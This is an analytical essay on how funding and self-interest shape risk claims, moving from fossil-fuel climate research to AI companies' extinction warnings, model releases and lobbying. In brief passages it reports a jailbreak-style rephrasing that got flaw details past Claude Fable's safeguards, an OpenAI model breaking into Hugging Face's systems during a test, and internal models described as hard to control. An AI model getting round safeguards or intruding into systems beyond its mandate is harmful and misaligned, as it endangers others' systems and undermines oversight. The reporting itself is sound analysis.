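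His employer, the Smithsonian Institution, shares the blame. It received his grants, kept part of the money for overheads, and had agreed not to name the Southern Company as a funder without permission. Soon replied that money had never influenced his research. His belief that the sun causes much of the recent warming predated the Southern Company's grants, so this may be another case of a funder choosing a researcher whose views already suited it, though readers still needed to know about the money.

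### Forecasts of economic ruin

Fossil-fuel companies told the public to worry less about the climate and more about the economy. In *Weaponizing economics*, Franta (2021) follows a group of economists whom industry organisations hired repeatedly for more than 25 years.

In 1991 the American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association of the US oil industry, commissioned the consultancy Charles River Associates to estimate the cost of cutting American carbon dioxide emissions by 20%. The firm's economist David Montgomery concluded that this would require a tax of $200 a ton and leave national output 1.7% lower in 2020. A loss of that size would not be ruinous, since an economy that would otherwise have doubled would still grow by about 97%. The US Department of Energy, under a president who also opposed such cuts, had put the necessary tax at $500 a ton.

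The catastrophic framing came mostly from the publicity. In a 1992 letter to the New York Times, the institute's executive vice president, William O'Keefe, warned that output could fall by 2% in the second half of the 1990s, about twenty years earlier than Montgomery had forecast. He did not mention that the institute had paid for the study. Five years later, before the climate treaty talks in Kyoto, the oil company Mobil ran newspaper advertisements warning of measures that "could wreak havoc on nations" and targets that might prove "financially crippling". The advertisements cited a new report from Charles River Associates without saying who had funded it. The consultancy's original 1991 report had named its sponsor, but few of the people who heard the numbers would have read it.

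The results depended heavily on four assumptions in the economists' model:

- An economy without climate policy already works as well as it can, so any limit on emissions must make people poorer.
- People cut emissions mainly by using less energy.
- Clean energy will always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times as much in an optimistic case.
- The benefits of preventing climate change don't count.

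For example, a law that cost $100 billion and prevented $150 billion of damage would appear in the model as a $100 billion loss. The assumption about clean energy is also out of date, because solar and wind power are now often cheaper than new fossil-fuel plants.

At a press conference in 1993, somebody asked Montgomery whether his latest study for the institute was independent and scientific or designed to meet his client's expectations. "It was certainly the first," he said. He could have been sincere, since a client that knows what a method will produce has no need to interfere with the results. His colleague Paul Bernstein later told Franta that he thought the institute had known the models would show a cost. Bernstein still considered the work sound, but regretted that he had been unable to tell "the whole story". He thought the models suited comparisons between ways of reaching the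 same climate target, but not decisions about whether to act at all.

Bernstein also pointed out that other modellers, including a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had produced similar work. Fossil-fuel companies helped to fund that group too, so this support is weaker than it seems. The critics also had interests. In 1998 Charles River Associates estimated that the Kyoto treaty would cost the United States $100 billion a year, ten times as much as the Clinton administration had calculated. The administration had negotiated the treaty and wanted the Senate to accept it. In 2005 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, commissioned a rival study, according to which a climate bill could increase employment.

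Franta believes the consultants played a key part in defeating a series of American climate policies. Senator James Inhofe cited their numbers in Congress for more than a decade and said in 2013 that, as far as he knew, nobody had challenged the consultancy. In 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, saying the agreement would eliminate 6.5 million jobs by 2040. His figures came from a report that Montgomery, Bernstein and others, by then at another firm, wrote for a business-funded group that opposed regulation. But it is hard to show that the numbers changed anyone's vote. Inhofe dismissed the science of global warming and is unlikely to have supported these bills even if the estimates had been lower. Franta discloses that he has worked as a consulting expert in lawsuits over climate change, where his historical research could be useful.

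### What Exxon's scientists projected

Sincerely believing a one-sided forecast is different from privately accepting one account while publicly promoting another. Exxon's files offer a rare chance to compare what a company knew with what it told the public. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. Twelve of them contained a total of 16 numerical forecasts of warming, made between 1977 and 2003.

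They compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed. Ten of the 16 (63%) matched the observed rate of warming within the margin of error. If each graph or table counts once, however many scenarios it contains, ten of 12 (83%) matched. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, while academic and government models from the same period gave 0.19°C. The company's scientists were about as uncertain as independent scientists, and their range of uncertainty excluded the possibility that burning fossil fuels would cause no warming.

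In public, Exxon's executives stressed doubts about climate science instead. An internal 1988 memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000, after Exxon had merged with Mobil, its chief executive Lee Raymond wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million, because the models were not good enough. An Exxon projection from 1982 had put the difference in temperature at 1.3°C.

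ExxonMobil answered that its understanding had developed along with everybody else's. A spokesman told Scientific American that the company's climate research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed and publicly available. This is a fair reply to the charge that Exxon hid all of its science. Five of the 12 documents with forecasts were published papers, and one of them, from 1985, contained the most accurate forecast of the rate of warming.

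But few shareholders or newspaper readers study climate journals. The company told the public something different from what it told scientists, and its public message suited its business. The files can't prove what Raymond believed, since a chief executive may distrust his own researchers, but an honest account would still have mentioned that their models contradicted him. The researchers' findings also deserve extra weight as evidence about the climate, because their employer stood to lose if they were right.

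Supran and his co-authors also declared interests of their own. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a foundation created by heirs to an oil fortune, supported Supran's work. He and Naomi Oreskes had advised on lawsuits against oil companies, and Oreskes had been a paid consultant to a law firm suing ExxonMobil. In Nisbet's data, a separate family foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, was the main backer of Inside Climate News, which helped uncover the Exxon documents in 2015. Green donors therefore paid for some of both the investigation and the analysis. Readers don't have to take the results on trust, however, because ExxonMobil itself has published some of the documents and the researchers released their data and code.

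Supran and colleagues also report that ExxonMobil gave money to the Cato Institute. The institute's theory of how organisations exaggerate threats is still useful, and it applies equally well to an oil company's forecasts of economic havoc.

### Both sides' money by 2025

Climate philanthropy has grown greatly since Nisbet's study. In 2018, 29 foundations pledged $4 billion over five years. ClimateWorks, which itself distributes such money, estimates that foundations and individuals worldwide gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion in 2023 to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Most of this money does not fund public warnings.

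Alarm may attract donors for a while, but it has not given some of the best-known campaign groups a dependable income. In November 2025, 350.org, which had organised protests against oil pipelines, announced that it would suspend its work in the United States and several other countries because it expected its income to fall by about a quarter in 2025 and 2026. The New York Times reported the same month that the Sierra Club had lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it had in 2019. Donations to environmental groups surged after Trump's first election victory in 2016, which fits the theory that such groups compete for frightened donors. His second victory did not end these two groups' difficulties, although the planet had become warmer and their opponents more powerful.

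Some donors now want fewer warnings of catastrophe. In October 2025 Bill Gates, who has spent billions of dollars on clean energy, criticised a "doomsday view" and wrote that climate change would not end humanity. He urged governments and donors to judge climate spending by how much it improves people's lives, and to protect budgets for health and farming in poor countries. His foundation works on both, and he invests in energy companies, so he too has an interest in where the money goes. Groups that hope for his support have a new reason to tone down their warnings.

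Climate Power, which campaigns against fossil-fuel companies, estimated in January 2025 that oil and gas interests had spent $445 million on political donations, lobbying and advertising during the previous two-year election cycle. The group benefits from a large total, though much of its information comes from public filings. Unlike Brulle's $900 million, the figure covers only attempts to influence politics and public opinion. But it too overstates what oil companies spent on arguing about the climate, because they also lobby about taxes, exports and drilling permits. Some political groups don't have to name their donors, so the estimate probably misses other spending.

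## AI companies that warn about their own products

Some AI companies warn the public about the dangers of their own products, whereas ExxonMobil's executives encouraged the public to doubt the dangers of fossil fuels. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the May 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three run frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, and they continued building them after signing. Many critics think the warnings are a kind of advertising.

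### The argument that doom is marketing

A company that calls its product dangerous implies that it is powerful, and powerful products attract customers and investors. Critics conclude that companies issue warnings to attract them. This does not follow, because a warning may help sales even if the company would have given it anyway.

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and merely replaces hope with fear. He was criticizing academics and journalists, not companies. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the word with a complaint by the writer Cory Doctorow about Meta, which tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, a power Doctorow calls a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds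 publicizes the company's claim for free. According to the marketing theory, AI companies now write criti-hype about their own products.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the most direct case that warnings of catastrophe help to sell AI. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Such a machine would surely also be capable of routine work such as answering emails. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, but writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising" and helps to sell the product "intentional or not". He leaves open whether companies issue warnings for that purpose.

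Other critics think the warnings help companies by distracting people from present problems. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, starts with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to ask for more research. He argues that AI executives draw attention to future catastrophes instead. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a pause in building stronger models, but none of the executives among them observed it. European politicians were then negotiating a law on present problems such as discrimination. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction warning and praising the industry's voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is unlikely. He thinks executives probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. The order of events fits his account, but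 he cites no internal company documents. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns on the present harms of automated decisions and so competes with extinction warnings for attention.

In April 2026, the linguist Emily Bender made a similar complaint in the BBC's "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". She called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Outsiders can test at least some such claims, as they did with the two models described below.

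In *Ask Me Anything!*, Bareis examined company websites, statements by prominent technology figures, and New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. Bareis identifies four building blocks of the excitement about chatbots: talk of doom or salvation, presenting chatbots as sources of knowledge, dwelling on their uncanny behaviour, and staging a contest between technology giants. Bareis argues that the promoters don't exactly lie, because they don't care whether their statements are true. The study explains how alarm spreads, but whether a speaker cares about the truth can't be judged from public statements. Bareis also lists executives together with academics such as Yoshua Bengio, who doesn't sell a chatbot.

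A warning makes a product more attractive only when the danger and the usefulness come from the same ability. Software that can break into a bank's network can also find the weak points for the bank, so a warning about it also describes what it can do. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames. He uses the example to show how strange the AI companies' behaviour is, and calls that behaviour "doom trolling". Nobody would buy a truck because it might catch fire, and software that its own makers can't control has more in common with that truck than with software that can find a bank's weak points.

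### GPT-2, withheld and released in 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained on the text of eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a prompt for a page or more. About half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld the full model and released a version 8% of its size because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

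OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, admitted that it was unsure the decision was right, and said that other researchers could reproduce the model. It did not mention extinction. The catastrophic framing came from the press. OpenAI had given a few journalists access before publishing, and one of the resulting headlines was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". The EFF, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a list of dangers without seriously assessing them, and that researchers could not check the list without the model. Giving journalists access while refusing it to academics is the best evidence in this case that OpenAI wanted publicity.

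OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, explains that the delays gave people time to study the risks before each release. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the half-sized one 6.72 and the quarter-sized one 6.07, so releasing the full model added little to the danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. But when OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

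Outsiders had also rebuilt GPT-2. One of them, Vanya Cohen, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding it did more to slow research on detecting fake text than to stop people copying the model. Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute that had also released a model gradually, approved of the caution but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called the staged release a useful experiment, although OpenAI was a member of his organisation.

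The fear was therefore a reasonable guess about what the model could do, but it exaggerated what people would do with it. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), now calls it "a misplaced worry" and says the company learned from it to release stronger models step by step. That lesson fits OpenAI's commercial interests, since the company now sells its models to the public.

OpenAI certainly gained attention. On 22 July 2019, between the announcement and the full release, it also received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. The timing suggests that the warning helped, but Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, gave a different reason in a June 2019 email to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates. Confino (2024) reports that the exchange led to Microsoft's investment in AI.

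*Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) is an email exchange that became public as a court exhibit, with long passages blacked out. Scott admits that he had been dismissive when AI laboratories were competing at games. He changed his mind when Microsoft needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT, a Google language model, and concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition". Nadella replied that Scott's email explained why he wanted to go ahead. The readable passages mention neither GPT-2 nor any danger. Google had published BERT in full, without an alarming announcement, and it still frightened Microsoft. The exchange is good evidence that powerful AI attracts investors, but it also shows that a company can demonstrate a powerful model without warning that it is dangerous.

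### Claude Mythos, restricted in 2026

Three of the people credited on the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped to found Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company withheld a model of its own, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing* also warned that if such abilities spread to careless or hostile users, the damage to economies and national security "could be severe".

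Anthropic gave more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. It described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another flaw had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. The programs' maintainers had already repaired both. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once the company releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the document was written by April. Readers still had to take the total of "thousands" of flaws on trust.

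*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the main results of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had used the same kinds of test since 2023. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, a sequence of 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

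AISI's tests supported Anthropic's claim of a real advance, but the simulated network had no active defenders, as The Decoder reports, so the results don't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. Mythos's lead was also uneven and brief. It solved more than 85% of the easier exercises, about the same as several rivals, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*. In a later round, a newer version of Mythos finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, but AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three, as many as the first version.

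The security company AISLE questioned whether finding software flaws required a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how the company took code containing some of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models that anyone can download. All eight models found the best-known flaw, according to *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the test. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that companies use to measure and charge for AI use.

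But AISLE had picked out the relevant code first, which is much of the work. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the small models had recognised the flaws in 18 out of 18 cases but had raised false alarms in 12 out of 18. If one piece of code in a thousand contained a serious flaw, a tool with that error rate would produce 666 false alarms for each real discovery. AISLE has its own interest, because it promotes a rival system for finding flaws, which it has advertised as ranking ahead of every frontier laboratory in some categories.

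Independent opinion was divided. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama", according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified (Willison 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The warning gained further support in July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

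The restricted release also made business sense. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations received early access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. This resembles a free trial for some of the world's largest buyers of software. By October the company had turned the arrangement into a standing programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

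Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos, but this may have cost it little. *Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts* cites a Financial Times report that a shortage of computing power was delaying a wider release. If that second-hand account is right, the company could not have served everyone anyway. Anthropic's warning about the model was largely accurate, and the company probably profited from it. No published figures separate the sales due to the warning from those due to the model's ability.

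### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic put a successor, Claude Fable 5, on general sale on 9 June 2026, according to the unofficial site mythos.one. Fable passed risky questions to a weaker model. Access to Mythos 5, the same model without that precaution, stayed restricted. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline.

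The order hurt the company just as it was preparing to sell shares. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that investors now had to consider the risk that the government might switch off the company's main product overnight. News reports traced the order to Amazon, whose researchers had gotten information about software flaws from Fable by rephrasing a question and had told the White House. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sold competing models, so observers could read its report as either public-spirited or self-serving.

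Anthropic now called the flaws minor and said that GPT-5.5 would reveal the same information without any trick. This does not contradict its warning in April, which concerned an unrestricted model rather than one way around Fable's safeguards. But each message suited the company at the time, and a company's reassurance about a product it wants back on the market deserves little weight by itself. Dozens of security executives supported Anthropic in an open letter. They were better placed to judge, although some of their firms use such models to find flaws in their own code. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the models had returned on 1 July.

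The episode weakens the idea that a frightening reputation is always good for business. David Linthicum, an industry analyst, told Roytburg that anybody who spends trillions on something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest. The episode is weaker evidence about Anthropic's sincerity, because a warning that harms the speaker shows sincerity only if the speaker could foresee the harm, and few people expected this order. The order also can't be blamed entirely on the warning, since the government had already blacklisted Anthropic in March after a quarrel about military use of its models.

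### Companies that don't warn

If warnings of extinction helped sell technology, the largest technology companies would probably give them. The journalist Garrison Lovely examined whether they do in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* in December 2024. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, but Lovely found that Elon Musk was the only current leader of a large technology company who had explicitly said that AI might end humanity.

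Most other technology executives dismissed the idea of an AI catastrophe or avoided the subject. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called it "overhyped" in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Two years earlier he had met Elon Musk to try to persuade him to stop talking about the danger, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models. He said in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Nvidia gained more from the AI boom than any other company while Huang played down the danger, and its value grew roughly eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

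Lovely's survey is a strong reply to anyone who blames extinction warnings on a conspiracy of large technology companies, but a weaker one to critics of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips across the industry and Meta earns its money from advertisements, so neither has to convince investors that a single invention will change history. A young company with huge costs and little revenue may gain from extinction warnings that would embarrass an established company.

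Lovely also compared what the founders said before and after they had companies to promote. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, when his company was famous, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. An essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. Anthropic's Dario Amodei followed his earlier warnings with a long essay in October 2024 about how well things might go. Lovely thinks investors, lawyers and regulators made both men more cautious as their companies grew.

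The early statements suggest that the founders held these beliefs before they could earn much from them. The beliefs may still have become useful later, for example in recruiting engineers who shared them. The later statements are harder to interpret. Lovely takes the softer tone as a sign that warning of catastrophe was no longer profitable, if it ever had been. A critic could reply that a company is adjusting its message to its interests if it warns while it needs attention and stops when it needs respectable customers.

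### Reports that the companies softened their language

In June 2026, The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* offered another explanation for the softer tone. It claimed that bankers wanted less frightening language before the companies sold shares to the public. It argued that danger appeals to people who want to be early, but not to a purchasing manager who could lose her job for choosing a reckless supplier. It also cited a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier.

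The evidence that bankers asked AI companies to tone down their warnings is weak. The article comes from a firm that sells editorial services to businesses, and it relies on Newport's account of investors who spoke off the record. At least one company had not yet toned down its warnings. That same month, Newport complained about a new Anthropic report, "When AI builds itself", which described AI systems improving themselves beyond human control.

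OpenAI's language had already changed by April 2026, when Olson (2026) observed in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* that Altman and his peers had moved from warning about the end of civilisation to warning about job losses. She regards both warnings as sales pitches. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described Altman's statement of principles later that month as more conciliatory, and TechRadar noted that little of it was about artificial general intelligence, a machine able to match people at almost any mental task. Yet Altman still wrote about preventing "catastrophic harm" and about new pathogens that AI might help people create. He also accepted that companies might have to solve serious safety problems before going further.

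OpenAI had been moving away from talk of extinction for more than two years, and it is unproven that the industry as a whole suddenly did the same in mid-2026. Any such change would have been short-lived, because employees made extinction front-page news again in September.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had been a researcher for four months. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards machines that improve themselves. He wrote that people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." His post had 142 million views within days, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

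Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw his statements as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

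Coxon's own warning is difficult to explain as advertising. He gave up his job, and employees who resign normally lose their unvested shares, which a company grants in stages to those who stay. Leaving after four months, just before the sale, probably cost him a lot of money. He gained fame, which some people value more, but he used it to attack the companies that had employed him. His sincerity is good evidence that some staff believe the warnings, but it doesn't show why their chief executives give them.

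Hubinger's case is less clear because he kept his job. He told the public that the risk from current models was low but that he feared their much stronger successors. Such a warning doesn't necessarily discourage people from buying the current model, and investors might even take it as a promise of rapid progress. But a company would hardly choose to publicize that it had no plan.

Anthropic's official reply was much milder. A spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about benefits and risks. Anthropic also supported a lawful way for companies to slow their releases together. Politicians reacted more strongly. Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of racing to build "a death machine", and even Senator Ted Cruz, who is usually keen to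 beat China to better AI, said the technology needed guardrails. The British politician Darren Jones called for an international treaty. He acknowledged that some people attributed the warnings to "marketing hype" before the share sales, but thought governments had to act either way.

These reactions count against Kayser-Bril's theory that talk of extinction keeps regulators away. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence and halting data centre construction, which would cost the industry far more than a rule against discrimination. The companies may still have hoped for milder rules that suited them, but that has to be judged from their lobbying and what they tell investors.

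On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. If extinction warnings were only advertising, one would expect staff to be calmer in private than their employers are in public, not more worried. The claim that a company has something too powerful to release is flattering as well as alarming, and readers can't check what unnamed employees say. But the report is consistent with Coxon's account and with what an employee of a leading company told Lovely about a year before his article, that the concern in private was "usually" genuine.

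The warnings did not stop Anthropic from selling about $81 billion of shares in November, the largest such sale on record, the Associated Press reported. The company's revenue and models may be enough to explain the demand, so the sale shows only that investors will tolerate extinction warnings such as Hubinger's, not that they pay extra for them.

### Sincere warnings and convenient remedies

Newport thinks the companies are at fault whether or not they believe their own warnings. He argues that if they believe their products could destroy humanity, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

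The companies' third answer is that less careful rivals would carry on without them. Newport says they are posing as reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology. Their argument might still be true. If one company withdrew, its competitors would remain, and the GPT-2 and Mythos cases both suggest that others soon catch up. Someone who fears AI could sincerely conclude that a cautious company should stay in the lead.

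The conflict of interest is most serious when a company concludes that the safest course is to build the dangerous technology itself, and to build it first. Believing that AI is dangerous does not by itself earn a company anything, and may bring regulators, lawsuits and worried customers, but this further conclusion earns it a great deal. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going. A listener can therefore take the warning seriously and still be suspicious of the remedy, much as Yandle's bootlegger cared less about the principle of a Sunday law than about its details.

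## What AI companies tell lawmakers and investors

AI companies have to give lawmakers and investors more than a warning of extinction, because lawmakers must decide which companies to regulate and investors must judge what a share is worth. The companies' letters, lobbying reports and financial filings can be compared with what they tell the public.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI research group, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, models that anyone can download and change. He said lobbyists were using the fear to argue for laws that would hurt open-source developers. Two years later David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic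 was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said harmed start-ups.

Rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. If every developer had to spend $5 million a year on audits, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%. Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting small developers, so the exemptions are the first thing to check. A duty to be able to shut a model down would also favour OpenAI and Anthropic over an open-source rival, even one as large as Meta. The two companies can switch off a model that runs on their own servers, but nobody can recall copies that strangers have downloaded.

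Ng and Sacks had financial interests too. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, which save money if good models are free. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still held stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, though he disputed the newspaper's account.

### What OpenAI asked for in Washington and Brussels

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models, which gave critics some of their best evidence. Six days later, OpenAI proposed on its website that companies and open-source projects should be free to build weaker models without licences or audits. This exemption would have covered OpenAI's small rivals at the time, but licensing could have stopped one of them from catching up.

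OpenAI asked for lighter rules in Europe. In 2022 it told officials that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to European Commission documents that Billy Perrigo obtained and reported on in Time in June 2023. Earlier drafts of the EU's AI Act suggested treating all general-purpose models as high-risk, which would have imposed strict requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 dropped this proposal and gave the makers of such models fewer duties.

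Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same change, so the documents don't show that OpenAI caused it. The two companies wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose, such as screening job applicants. This would have moved the burden from the builders of large models to their customers, many of which are smaller.

A company trying to shut out rivals with heavy regulation would be unlikely to ask to avoid that regulation. But regulatory capture can also produce weak rules, and OpenAI's conduct in Brussels fits this kind of capture better than the kind Ng described. Its position in Washington later moved in the same direction. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be "disastrous".

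### Two Californian bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could also have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would drive engineers out of California and that the federal government should set such rules. Two former employees replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was now opposing an actual bill. Anthropic at first offered its support only if legislators weakened the bill. It wanted the state to focus on punishing companies after a catastrophe instead of enforcing detailed standards beforehand. Legislators accepted several of its changes, and in August Dario Amodei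 wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, without fully endorsing the bill, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

SB 1047 exempted small developers but could still have affected them. Start-ups that built products on Meta's free models might have lost access to new ones if Meta had stopped releasing them for fear of being sued. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

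Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. Its main provisions require companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the law and noted that leading companies already followed similar practices. The law therefore cost Anthropic little, and it stopped competitors from saving money by abandoning those practices. OpenAI did not endorse the law. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government.

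The table compares each position with the law or bill under discussion at the time.

| Position | Duties on the company itself | Duties on smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: license the most capable US models | Tighter | Tighter only for those that catch up |
| OpenAI, 2022–23: don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk in the EU | Looser | Looser for model builders, possibly heavier for business users |
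| OpenAI, 2024: reject SB 1047 | Looser | No direct change; keeps free models available |
| Anthropic, July 2024: weaken SB 1047 | Looser than the draft | No direct change |
| Anthropic, August 2024: cautiously favour the amended SB 1047 | Tighter than existing law | No direct change; free models at some risk |
| Anthropic, 2025: endorse SB 53 | Slightly tighter | Mostly exempt |
| OpenAI, 2025: accept EU or federal commitments in place of state rules | Looser | Little change, since most were exempt |
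| Anthropic, 2026: draft federal bill | Looser than the main bill in Congress | Depends on the final exemptions |

Only OpenAI's licensing proposal clearly fits Ng's theory, and OpenAI later dropped the proposal. Sacks is right that Anthropic supported state regulation, but the laws it supported mostly exempted the start-ups he said they would harm. Amodei made this point in his reply to Sacks and added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

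Lobbying reports are of limited help because companies must disclose how much they spend and on which subjects, but not whether they wanted a rule made stricter or weaker. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, whose leaders rarely mention extinction, spent about $24 million.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

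On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported that month in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash". Outside evaluators who test models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

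Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved after the Commerce Department's June order took its two best models offline. A hearing would protect any company from an arbitrary order, including a rival that the government disliked. But it would be very hard to prove that a catastrophe is imminent when even the developer has trouble measuring how its models behave. And if evaluators don't need a licence, a company may be able to choose a lenient evaluator.

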